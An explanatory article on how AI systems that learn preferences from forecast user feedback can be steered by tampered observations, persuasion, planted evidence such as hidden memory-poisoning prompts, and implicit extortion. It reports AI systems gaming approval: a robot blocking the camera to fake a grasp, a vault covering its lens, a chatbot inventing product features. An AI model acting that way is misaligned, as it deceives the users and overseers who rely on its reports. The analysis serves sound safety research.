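# Manipulation risks when AI learns preferences by forecasting what users will observe

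## What does it mean to learn preferences from a forecast of what a user will observe?

In preference learning, a machine learning system infers what a person wants from evidence instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote down. The evidence is usually feedback, such as a rating or a choice between two options. Because feedback takes people's time, some systems forecast what a person will see, believe or say, and then act on the forecast as though the person had responded. Chatbots and video recommenders already work partly in this way, and AI safety researchers have proposed using the method to supervise much more capable systems. But anyone, including another AI system, who can change what the person sees or thinks, or tamper with the forecast, can change what the system takes the person to want.

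### Learning from feedback

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes joint work with DeepMind, gives an early and clear example in which a simulated robot learns to do a backflip. The robot starts by moving at random. Every so often, a human evaluator watches two short clips of it and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. The algorithm then searches for the reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, that best explains the evaluator's picks. Through reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error to get a higher score. The cycle repeats, with the evaluator comparing the pairs of clips the algorithm is least certain about.

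Training the robot to do a backflip took about 900 bits of feedback and less than an hour of the evaluator's time. Over the same period, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. So even in this simple set-up, the robot practised almost entirely without a human watching, and the learned reward function predicted the evaluator's judgements instead.

Language model developers use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is now one of several stages in training a commercial model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective".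 Developers therefore have to limit the optimisation, because if they push it too far, the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving.

### From collected feedback to predicted feedback

Meta has built a system that makes the forecast explicit. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a reply, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a million logged replies, oversampled those with hearts until they made up a tenth of the data, and trained a classifier, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a given reply would receive a heart.

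Meta used P[Love] to predict how users would react to a new model before release, and to train models alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions in later live tests. The version trained with the most weight on P[Love] raised that rate by 28% in a live test, and a version with a more moderate weight raised it by 9.7%.

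Too much of this training produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts went up, and P[Love] tended to score refusals lower even when refusing was right. Han and colleagues do not claim to optimise users' real satisfaction and describe the heart as a practical stand-in. The forecast was good and users did leave the hearts, but the 28% figure counts a heart the same way whether a chatbot earns it by being useful or by signing off affectionately.

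Recommendation systems similarly learn preferences by predicting survey answers. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on four- and five-star videos as valued. Most viewers never fill in the survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone would answer. It checks the predictions against real answers withheld from training. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) also describes combining large-scale surveys with machine learning to model what viewers care about.

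### State, observation, belief and judgement

These products forecast only the last step in a chain, the user's response. A thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center also includes a forecast of what people will observe before they respond. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. A predictive model takes in the camera feed and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good. A second model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage should please them most.

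Five symbols are enough to describe this and every other design in the area:

- $a$ is the action the system takes.
- $s$ is the resulting state of the world, including the condition of the camera.
- $o$ is what the user observes.
- $b$ is what the user then believes.
- $j$ is the user's judgement: a rating, a choice or a statement, with higher values for greater approval.

In the simplest case each depends only on the one before it, $a \to s \to o \to b \to j$, and the expected judgement of an action is

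$$\mathbb{E}[j \mid a] = \sum_{s,o,b} P(s \mid a)\,P(o \mid s)\,P(b \mid o)\,\mathbb{E}[j \mid b].$$

The system that infers the user's preferences and acts on them is the *learner*. The model that predicts $o$, $b$ or $j$ is the *forecaster*, which may be part of the learner or sit beside it. Writing $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ for the forecaster's estimate, the learner chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \hat{\mathbb{E}}[j \mid a].$$

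The *observation channel* is whatever carries facts from $s$ to $o$, such as a camera, a page of product reviews, or an assistant's summary of the news. The chain is a simplification, since real users bring old beliefs and moods to each judgement, but it shows where errors can enter. In the chain, $s$ affects $j$ only through $o$ and $b$, so two states of the world that look the same to the user get the same judgement.

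A forecaster can predict any of the last three links. "The camera will show a diamond on the pedestal" is a forecast of $o$. "The owner will think the diamond is safe" is a forecast of $b$. An owner who has heard about a thief who fools cameras might see perfect footage and still doubt that the diamond is safe. "The owner will approve of the plan" is a forecast of $j$. An owner who rightly believes the diamond is safe might still object that the vault broke a visitor's arm. P[Love] predicts $j$ directly from a reply, while the SmartVault predicts $o$ and then $j$. Neither has a separate term for $b$. Some later training methods try to fill this gap, including one that simulates an action's consequences before asking for a judgement.

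Even a perfect forecast of $j$ would leave a further gap between what people say and what they value. The forum essay *What is ambitious value learning?* considers learning a person's utility function, a complete ranking of outcomes, from their behaviour. According to the discussion below the essay, a system needs a good model of the mistakes people make if it is to do better than the person would have done. Without one, it will treat mistaken choices as preferences.

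### The human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, the first author of the SmartVault report, had earlier proposed the purest version of acting on predicted feedback. His post survives as *Human in counterfactual loop* on Arbital, an explanatory website. It starts from three familiar arrangements, in which a machine runs without supervision, does what a human tells it, or acts while a human watches and can override it. Christiano adds a fourth, in which the machine does what it predicts a human would have told it to do.

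1. Whenever the system needs feedback on a decision, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one decision in 100,000.
2. On heads, the system consults a human, supplies the relevant context and collects the answer, which may arrive long after the decision.
3. On tails, it consults nobody.
4. In either case it predicts what the human would eventually say if the coin had come up heads, and it uses that prediction in making the decision, as if the human had actually said it.

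The last step is unusual because the decision uses the prediction even when the human is actually consulted. The consultation serves to supply training data and give the forecaster a definite event to forecast. As long as the forecaster cannot predict how the coin will land, its task is an ordinary conditional forecast of what the human will say if the coin lands heads.

Forecasting the overseer's answer, and asking for the real one only rarely, makes oversight cheaper. At Christiano's odds, a machine that makes a million decisions a day would consult its overseer about ten times, so one person could oversee many machines. The machine can also act in seconds on a question that would take a person hours. Since the real answer isn't needed quickly, the person can think for longer. In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), Christiano says that a proper evaluation might mean spending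 several hours on a choice the machine made in one second. The overseer could even be a group or, in Christiano's extreme example, a whole democracy.

The proposal also has an advantage over fixed rules, because nobody has to list the bad cases in advance if the forecaster can predict that the overseer would object to them. For example, a trading system told to buy any asset whose expected price is higher tomorrow might buy one that a court is about to freeze, or one that causes an ethical scandal.

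Christiano's post on Arbital gives two reasons to keep real consultations with the overseer. An overseer who is very rarely consulted will have forgotten how to do the job, and a weak forecaster needs the data. A strong forecaster could manage with much less data, since anyone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess the speaker's view of a plan to drop them.

Christiano's companion post on Arbital, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, explains why the coin has to be unpredictable. Ordinary machine learning trains a system on one set of cases and uses it on another, and the two sets can come to differ. If people instead label a random sample of the cases the system meets in use, drawn after the system has decided, nothing noticeable distinguishes the checked cases from the rest. A system that behaves well when people check must then also behave well when they don't.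 Christiano thinks this is overkill for most current purposes and close to what practitioners do anyway. In the interview with Kumar, he described a more efficient way of choosing cases: asking about the decisions where feedback would reduce uncertainty most. That probably teaches the forecaster more per question, but it gives up the guarantee, which depends on a random draw.

Christiano argues that with a strong forecaster, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from an error that real human oversight would also have made. With a weak forecaster, the system may make mistakes that a human would have caught. In *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's summary of a $50,000 grant for the project, he also identifies the difficulty of overseeing domains too complex for operators to reason about unaided. He concedes that every form of oversight depends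 on the overseen system cooperating. He considers the forecaster a minor addition to the many parts that can already fail, such as the communication channel, the human's understanding of the situation and the code that responds to the human's answer.

That seems fair for the threat he had in mind, a system that tries to bypass its own overseer, but less obviously fair if somebody else can tamper with the same parts. The random draw guarantees only that the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones. If the person consulted on heads is looking at doctored footage, the forecaster will learn to predict that person's answers accurately, and every check will pass.

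### Why a forecast of observations is not a forecast of the world

This kind of error has already happened in training, without any saboteur. In OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Here $s$ was a failed grasp, but $o$ looked like a success, so the evaluators' $b$ and $j$ were those of people watching a success. The researchers repaired the observation channel by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

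Better forecasting would not have stopped the learner from choosing a plan that fools the user. Suppose the SmartVault can follow one of two plans (the numbers are invented). Plan A locks the doors, and the camera then shows the diamond in place 95% of the time. Plan B hangs a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and the camera shows a diamond 99% of the time whether or not a thief has been in. If people approve whenever they see a diamond, the expected judgement is 0.95 for plan A and 0.99 for plan B, so the learner chooses B. An inaccurate forecaster might rank the plans the wrong way round and protect the diamond by accident, but a perfect one would always lead the learner to choose plan B.

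More cameras make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible, but they don't want to rely on it. Enough cameras for today's plans may be too few for a more sophisticated planner. They also see something unstable in having to add sensors to protect a diamond from the system guarding it. A thief can also succeed without tampering with the cameras. In Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, so the picture never changes.

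Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that a good predictor of camera footage has to model both the world and the camera, since things outside the frame may affect what the camera shows later. The tampering must therefore figure somewhere in the forecaster's calculations, but the forecaster outputs only footage. Getting a model to report such facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A user can ask the forecaster what follows if the camera shows a diamond in the vault, but can't directly ask what follows if there is one. Hubinger and colleagues extend the point to language models, whose "camera" is the whole process that gathers text from the internet and turns it into training data. Attaching a web address to each document doesn't solve this, because the address is one more observation and somebody could have faked it. Much of their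 work is about safer ways to use such predictors than choosing actions directly, which is what a learner does when it picks the $a$ with the highest predicted $j$.

The robot's hand and the picture in front of the lens both came from the learner's own search for approval. Most analyses consider only the learner, the user and the world, but users increasingly read, shop and converse through other AI systems. An *outside AI* is any AI system, apart from the learner and its forecaster, that can affect the user, the user's surroundings or the forecaster's data. *Steering* is changing what the learner concludes about the user's preferences in order to serve some other aim. One commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* hoped that his deepest values would end up much the same whatever order he met new arguments in, "as long as I'm not subjected to optimization pressures from outside" that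 nobody had designed to help him. Similarly, a learner that treats forecasts as evidence of preferences depends on nobody else shaping $o$, $b$ or $j$.

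## How can another AI system steer what the learner concludes?

An outside AI can interfere with any link in the chain from the learner's action to the user's judgement. It can also leave the user alone and corrupt the forecast. If $m$ stands for whatever the outside AI does, the user's expected judgement becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[j \mid a, m] = \sum_{s,o,b} P(s \mid a,m)\,P(o \mid s,m)\,P(b \mid o,m)\,\mathbb{E}[j \mid b,m].$$

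The learner never sees this quantity. It works from an estimate, $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_D[j \mid a]$, which depends on the forecaster's training data and context, $D$. That leaves four routes for steering:

- **Tampering with the observation channel**, $m \to o \to b \to j$. The outside AI changes what the user sees.
- **Persuasion**, $m \to b \to j$, or $m \to j$ where the user's values change and not just their beliefs.
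- **Planted evidence**, $m \to D \to \hat{\mathbb{E}}_D[j \mid a]$. The outside AI changes what the forecaster learns from or reads.
- **Threats and promises**, $a \to m \to s \to o \to b \to j$. The outside AI watches what the learner does and makes the user's life better or worse in response.

Another AI system can plant evidence that changes the forecast but not the user's real response. Better forecasting can fix this. But when the system uses tampering, persuasion or threats to change the response itself, even a perfectly accurate forecast can mislead the learner.

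### Doctored observations and persuasion

A seller's AI that removes complaints from a review page tampers with the observation channel. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) define such tampering precisely in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They study an assistant and a human who share a goal that only the human knows. An action interferes with the human's observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative signal. A full set of reviews is more informative than a censored set because someone with the full set could produce the censored one without knowing how good the product is, but nobody could reconstruct the full set from the censored one that way. The picture in front of the SmartVault's lens is an extreme case of interference.

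Interference fools only a person who "observes naively", taking each observation at face value, as most people do with a thermometer. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, which are less certain but not systematically wrong. For example, a shopper who knew that a seller's AI deleted every complaint would learn nothing from a page without complaints.

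They also show that an assistant that fully shares the human's goal may still hide information to pass on something it knows privately, to find out what the human prefers, or to spare an error-prone human a confusing choice. So a monitor that flagged every loss of information would flag some helpful behaviour too.

Another AI system can steer the learner's conclusions without tampering, by persuading the user. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent crashes. The crashes are real, but hearing about them raises the traveller's estimate of the risk. Persuasion can also change how a person judges something without changing their beliefs, as when a coffee drinker comes to see grinding beans by hand as a pleasure instead of a chore. Experiments have measured how far AI systems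 can change people's opinions. A learner that infers preferences from later judgements has no obvious way to tell changes caused by persuasion from changes caused by the user's own reflection.

### Planted evidence

An outside AI can plant evidence in the forecaster's training data, for example by flooding a site with reviews from invented customers. More subtly, even without an attacker, a forecaster trained on AI-written text may come to predict other AI systems instead of people. Planted evidence can also enter through the context, everything the model reads while making a particular decision.

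Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes attempts of this sort against commercial assistants. Many assistants remember the user's preferences between conversations. Some websites offer a button that asks the visitor's assistant to summarise the page and also gives it a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Once stored, the assistant treats this instruction as the user's preference. Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all of them legitimate businesses. Their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The finding shows that businesses want this kind of influence and have easy tools for it, but Microsoft did not measure how many users received different advice as a result.

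Ordinary sales copy influences AI shoppers as well. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed language models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to one listing. They then raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. The full audit included 113,472 trials on seven models. For six kinds of sentence, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

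Some of that influence may be reasonable. A claim that 100,000 customers chose a product is useful information if it is true, and Buecheler and colleagues don't say that the models were irrational. But one of the largest premiums came from two sentences that mean the same thing, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" on one listing and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other. The prompt asked what to recommend to "a customer", without giving a particular person whose tastes the model could forecast. The audit therefore measures how planted text affects a recommendation, and only indirectly how it affects a forecast of one user's satisfaction.

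A seller can also have an AI write its product descriptions. In an experiment from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a model saw a shop page with eight products and each product's share of an AI buyer's purchases. It then rewrote one product's description to appeal to that buyer, under instructions not to invent features. The experimenters repeated the same 200 shopping trials with the new text, which had to convince only the AI buyer and no human customer, and measured the change in purchase share.

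A large number of offers may be enough to steer a learner, even if none of them is deceptive. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which agents for restaurants sell to agents for customers, sometimes using tactics such as invented awards, fabricated reviews and false health warnings about rivals. But customers also did worse in runs without any of these tactics when their agents saw 100 search results instead of three. Total customer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o as the customers' agent, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The experimenters suspect that the agents filled their context with poor options and then accepted an early offer. Newer, stronger models may cope better. If this explanation is right, though, an outside AI could steer a buyer's assistant by sending it many honest but mediocre offers early.

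### Threats and promises

Christiano's essay *Implicit extortion* explains how a manipulator can control a learning system without the explicit threat used in ordinary extortion. The manipulator causes something bad to happen each time the target fails to comply, and the target learns from experience to comply.

In Christiano's most blatant example, somebody sends the target a daily request for $100 and launches a cyberattack on any day the money doesn't arrive. A person would recognise the extortion at once, but a reinforcement learning algorithm might find that paying gets the best results. In a subtler version, a rival runs a smear campaign every time a company changes its product, and the company may conclude that its customers hate change.

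Punishing refusals can be cheap because the manipulator pays only for the punishments it carries out. Suppose the target has learned to comply but still tries something different 10% of the time, and the manipulator has to spend $500 to cause $150 of damage. Over ten requests for $100, the target pays nine times and refuses once. The manipulator collects $900, spends $500 and keeps $400. The target keeps paying because it learns that refusing costs $150, while paying costs only $100.

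Christiano gives a general condition for profit. Let $p$ be the manipulator's gain per dollar the target gives up, $d$ the damage to the target per dollar the manipulator spends, and $\varepsilon$ the fraction of occasions on which the target experiments. Extortion pays when

$$p \times d > \varepsilon.$$

In the example, $p = 1$ and $d = 150/500 = 0.3$, well above $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The condition is approximate because the target complies only $1-\varepsilon$ of the time. The exact threshold is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, or about 0.11 here. Punishment is expensive at the start, when the target hardly ever complies. Christiano's manipulator avoids this by starting with rewards, for example by sending back $20 for every $10 it receives, and switching to punishment once the habit has formed.

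Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem. A system that builds an explicit model of the world will learn that refusing an extortionist causes harm, and plan accordingly. If the extortionist is committed, giving in does have better consequences. The mistake is being the sort of system that gives in, because that attracts extortionists, and the resulting harm appears too slowly for ordinary reinforcement learning to connect it with giving in. People have some protection because they resent being pushed around and will retaliate even at a loss to themselves, but only when they notice what is happening. Christiano imagines a social network that subtly reduces the attention a user gets after a few days away.

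In Christiano's examples, the other AI targets the learning system. Extortion aimed at the user can also mislead a preference learner. Suppose a software vendor's AI slows down a user's files for a week whenever the user's assistant tries a rival product. The user notices the slowdown and complains honestly. The forecaster correctly predicts a complaint after any future trial, and the learner concludes that the user dislikes the rival's product. Avoiding the rival may be the right choice while the threat lasts, but the inferred preference is wrong, and the learner may keep acting on it after the vendor's AI has gone. A learner that relies on forecasts also experiments very little, so by Christiano's condition, manipulating it takes little effort.

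Readers of the essay asked how this differs from trade, or from carrying an umbrella because it might rain. Christiano answered that rain falls whether or not people would respond by carrying umbrellas, while a threat exists because somebody expects it to change the target's behaviour. A reputation for paying hurts the target when it deals with extortionists but helps it when it deals with trading partners. This works as a definition, but a learner can't apply it if it sees only a correlation between its choices and the user's complaints.

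Christiano doesn't regard implicit extortion as an existential risk. Any agent can practise it, so he expected the effects to "wash out in the long run". A commenter replied that systems able to plan over long periods would gain at the expense of systems that can't, and Christiano softened his claim to say that implicit extortion doesn't seem to have a big effect. Even if it has little effect on the balance of power between AI systems, an individual user could still be harmed if their assistant learns the wrong preferences.

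### A purchasing assistant

A worked example shows how much depends on what the learner forecasts (the numbers are invented). A purchasing assistant predicts the satisfaction score, between 0 and 1, that its user will report 30 days after a purchase, and buys whichever option has the higher forecast. Option A is worth 0.80 to the user and option B is worth 0.50. A user left in peace reports these values. The seller of B, however, runs an AI that stays in touch with its customers, and with probability $q$ this AI gets a buyer of B to report 0.95. Otherwise the buyer reports 0.50. Nobody interferes with buyers of A, so

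$$\mathbb{E}[j \mid A] = 0.80,$$

$$\mathbb{E}[j \mid B] = 0.95q + 0.50(1-q) = 0.50 + 0.45q.$$

An accurate forecaster makes the learner choose B when

$$0.50 + 0.45q > 0.80 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{0.30}{0.45} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

With $q = 0.8$, the forecast for B is 0.86. The assistant buys B, and the user gets something worth 0.50 when they could have had 0.80. The assistant could not detect the mistake from its records, because buyers of B do report 0.86 on average.

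A forecaster that did not account for the seller's AI would have predicted 0.50 for B and chosen A. One that accounted for it but put $q$ at 0.5 would have predicted 0.725 and also chosen A. The user loses out only when the forecaster's estimate of $q$ rises past two-thirds, because it then chooses B. In this example, greater accuracy is what lets the seller's AI steer the forecaster's choice.

The seller's AI could get the high scores through anything that changes how buyers actually respond. It could filter what they read about competing products, talk them into liking B, or offer a refund in return for a good rating. If it instead planted fake customer records and left real buyers alone, greater accuracy would help, because the forecaster would eventually learn that actual buyers of B report 0.50.

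Competition offers only limited protection, because once both sellers try to influence the scores, the scores mostly measure how well each seller does so. If the seller of A ran an equally effective AI, also with $q = 0.8$ and a target score of 0.95, the forecast for A would be 0.92 and the assistant would choose A again. But A's lead would shrink from 0.30 to 0.06, and the seller of B could overtake A by raising its own $q$ to 1.

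### The learner's own incentive

The purchasing assistant doesn't try to influence anybody, but many learners have a reason to. The SmartVault, for example, could win approval by covering its own camera with a picture.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, produced this effect in a shopping chatbot. They trained it on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, before finding out whether the purchase met their needs. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed an 8K screen, and the trained chatbot claimed that two of the options had one when neither did. The purchasing assistant would go back to choosing A if the outside AI were removed, but this simulation had no seller's AI, so the chatbot would continue to mislead its customers.

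A forum discussion, *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, puts the learner's incentive in more general terms. If a learner defines a user's preference for home delivery as "the human says home delivery, if asked", and home delivery is the easier request to satisfy, then the learner gains by forcing that answer. One way to rule this out is to require that no course of action has a predictable effect on what the learner will come to believe. If $P_t(\theta)$ is the learner's current probability that the user has preferences $\theta$, then

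$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}(\theta) \mid a] = P_t(\theta) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

A learner that reasons correctly about preferences that were settled before it first acted can still ask questions and change its mind, but it can't expect to push its own conclusion in a chosen direction. This limit applies only to the learner's own actions, so a seller's AI can still steer the conclusion if the learner mistakes the seller's influence for honest evidence.

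People disagree about how strong the learner's incentive is. In *Heroin model*, a thought experiment by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, an AI can give heroin to the person whose preferences it is learning. In the discussion, one commenter doubted that such an AI would change people to make them easier to please. It could treat the person as having a single compound preference, for one thing if they have had the drug and another if they haven't. The AI would then gain by switching the person to the drugged condition only if it scored that condition higher, and it could set the scores by watching whether the person seeks or avoids the switch. If they do neither, the two conditions score about the same and the incentive disappears. This argument seems right for a rational person whom the AI can observe beforehand. It is weaker for real people, who don't always avoid what they would later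 regret, and it doesn't apply to an outside AI with its own reasons to cause the switch.

The two problems reinforce each other when the outside AI's influence raises the score the learner is maximising. The purchasing assistant never persuades anyone, but it scores higher when it sends its user to a seller who does. Over many purchases it would learn to favour sellers with persuasive AI systems, which gives every seller a reason to get one. The two problems work against each other when the outside AI lowers the score. If B's seller tried to make buyers of A unhappy, the assistant would gain by shielding its user, but it might also block honest criticism of A.

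### What counts as manipulation?

Nobody has defined manipulation well enough to forbid it and allow everything else. Carroll and colleagues identify four elements that existing definitions use and find a difficulty with each.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Systems don't always act on this incentive, and they can influence people without it.

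Requiring *intent* in a definition of manipulation would separate systematic patterns of behaviour from accidents. On one account, an AI system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this, but a definition without intent will include behaviour that a system produced once by chance while exploring.

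Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion largely because it is covert. Someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they object. But people may not know, for example, how a system was trained, how it makes decisions or whether there is a system at all, and it is unclear which of these should matter. Surveys don't settle this, because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

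Judging harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The person's original state is a poor baseline, because people change anyway and often for the better, for instance by reading the news. Using a world without the system as the baseline invites political argument about which changes would have been good. Some influence that looks manipulative, such as changing the default on an organ donation form, also has good results.

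Some researchers avoid these questions by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition would include software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn faster, though such software has to influence pupils to be useful.

A further problem is that planted evidence need not affect the user at all. The companies in Microsoft's study were trying to change an assistant's memory, and the person's beliefs and values could have stayed the same. A definition of manipulation based on effects on people would exclude such cases. *Steering* includes them because the term refers to what the learner concludes. However, only the outside AI's "other aim" then distinguishes steering from helping a learner to understand its user, and an AI system's aim is about as hard to establish as its intent.

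### Whose preferences count after they have changed?

The loss of 0.30 in the purchasing example depends on B being worth 0.50 to the buyer, whatever the buyer later says. That value clearly holds if the seller's AI bribed the buyer to give a false score. But if it persuaded the buyer to sincerely love B, the buyer might reply that B is worth 0.95 and that the assistant chose well.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem by letting a person's way of evaluating outcomes change, sometimes because of what the AI does. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them but will become a conspiracy theorist and want more if he does. The first exposure scores -100 by his original standards and each later one scores +100 by his new ones, so an AI that adds up Bob's reactions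 as they happen comes out ahead from the third exposure on. No policy is best by both sets of standards. Most people would side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome, so the formal structure alone can't determine which standards are right.

They compare eight possible objectives for an AI system in this position.

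| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | It pays to change the user early and collect approval later |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the user ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | It can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the user would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the user do better than that |
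| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, provided the AI leaves their evolution alone | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| Myopic reward | The user's at the current step only | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One that somebody has selected as correct | Somebody has to make the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every one the user could come to have | Doing nothing is often the only option |

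A 30-day satisfaction score is close to the final-reward objective, which Carroll and colleagues describe as giving carte blanche for influence. Using the user's initial preferences instead would protect the buyer of B, but it gives odd results in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. An AI optimizing for his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

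ParetoUD, their own cautious proposal, permits a policy only if every version of the user likes it at least as well as the AI doing nothing. It then discards any permitted policy if another permitted policy is better for some version of the user and worse for none. In the purchasing example, the result depends on what "doing nothing" means. Suppose the persuaded buyer values B at 0.95 and still values A at 0.80. If a user without an assistant would buy neither product and get 0, both versions of the user prefer either purchase to none, so the rule permits B. If the user would have bought A unaided, the original version is worse off with B, so the rule forbids it.

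Outside AI systems further complicate the baseline. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how the person's preferences would have evolved if the AI, here the learner, had taken no action. If a seller's AI advertises to everyone, its effects are present whether or not the learner acts, so they count as part of the "natural" evolution of the user's preferences. A learner whose objective accepts natural change would then serve preferences that the seller's AI had created.

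A learner should not ignore every change in a person's preferences. Ordinary learning changes preferences too, and that change is often what people pay for when they hire a tutor or see a therapist. A buyer of B might also discover over 30 days that it is easier to repair than it looked, which would make the later score better informed. A learner that always relied on the earlier judgement would discard this evidence along with the seller's influence.

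In their earlier paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about the influence beforehand and afterwards. A social network could ask how much time someone would like to spend on it next month, use the answer in its recommendations, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking only afterwards isn't enough, since Bob approves once he has been converted. The earlier answer is harder for an outside AI to corrupt if the user gives it before that AI has reached them. The buyer of B could say on the day of purchase that messages from the seller shouldn't count towards the 30-day score. But people can't give advance instructions about reasons they haven't heard, and a buyer who ruled out everything the seller says would also rule out a truthful message explaining how to repair the product.

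## Why might the forecaster end up predicting the output of other AI systems?

An outside AI can change a forecast if the forecaster gives some probability to that AI having produced the thing being predicted, even if the AI never touches the user, the camera or the training data. Suppose a learner asks a forecaster to predict the review that its user will post of a new laptop. If the user lets an assistant draft their reviews, the most accurate forecast will predict what the assistant writes. If the assistant's developer has a deal with the laptop's manufacturer, the learner will mistake the assistant's promotion of the laptop for the user's opinion.

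Hubinger and colleagues argue that a forecaster can start to imitate a dangerous AI even before anyone has built one.

### Predicting whoever wrote the text

A language model that continues documents well has to account for who probably wrote them, because a doctor's letter and a teenager's text message continue differently. In an informal test, Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", and it produced several bland paragraphs about jobs and misuse. When they then asked it to complete "This article was written by", it wrote "an AI writer". When they put the same words straight after the heading, it gave the name Sophia. The bland paragraphs may have made an AI author more probable, or an authorship line so late in an article may itself have suggested one.

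This evidence is thin, because OpenAI had fine-tuned the model, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI, and the same settings gave different text when the researchers tried again later. But the researchers also give two general reasons to expect the problem to grow. As AI systems publish more, any given document is more likely to be theirs, and as they improve, high quality becomes stronger evidence that an AI produced the work. For example, an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was almost certainly played by leading human players, whereas by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer.

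Predicting an AI's output is harmless when the AI writes what its user wants, but it could be dangerous when the AI has aims of its own, even if the forecaster is less capable than that AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare the forecaster to a human researcher who tries hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. Following the resulting advice would be unwise even though the researcher is only human.

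### How a condition changes the likely author

Users get useful work out of a predictive model by *conditioning* it, which means having it predict what follows if a stated condition holds. For example, a prompt sets the condition that certain text exists, and the model predicts what would come next. Fine-tuning a model to give highly rated answers may have a similar effect, even though nobody states the condition.

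Let $H$ be the hypothesis that an AI with its own aims wrote the predicted text, and $c$ the condition. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(H \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(c \mid H)\,P(H) + P(c \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}.$$

Suppose that $P(H)$ starts at 1% and that the condition is 20 times likelier if such an AI wrote the text (both numbers are invented). Then

$$P(H \mid c) = \frac{20 \times 0.01}{20 \times 0.01 + 0.99} = \frac{0.20}{1.19} \approx 0.17.$$

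A second, independent condition of the same strength would raise the probability to 80%.

A 17% chance that an AI writes the review can be enough to reverse a learner's choice. Suppose the user would rate plan A at 0.45 and plan B at 0.40, but an AI trying to get plan B chosen would rate it at 1.0 and leave plan A at 0.45. The forecast for plan B is then $0.83 \times 0.40 + 0.17 \times 1.0 \approx 0.50$, which is above 0.45, so the learner picks the plan that the user likes less. The forecast is accurate if an AI really will write a sixth of such reviews, but the learner asked for a prediction of the review's text when it needed a prediction of the user's own rating.

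Hubinger and colleagues consider a more extreme condition, in which a full solution to the problem of making AI safe is published a year from now. Human researchers are unlikely to manage that, but a deceptive AI might publish something that looked like a solution to manipulate its readers. A good forecaster may give this explanation a higher probability. A request for one user's opinion of a laptop is much less likely to lead the forecaster to predict an AI's output, because people produce such opinions all the time. The risk rises if the learner asks for an idealised judgement, such as what the user would conclude after reading everything published about laptops, because no person could have written it.

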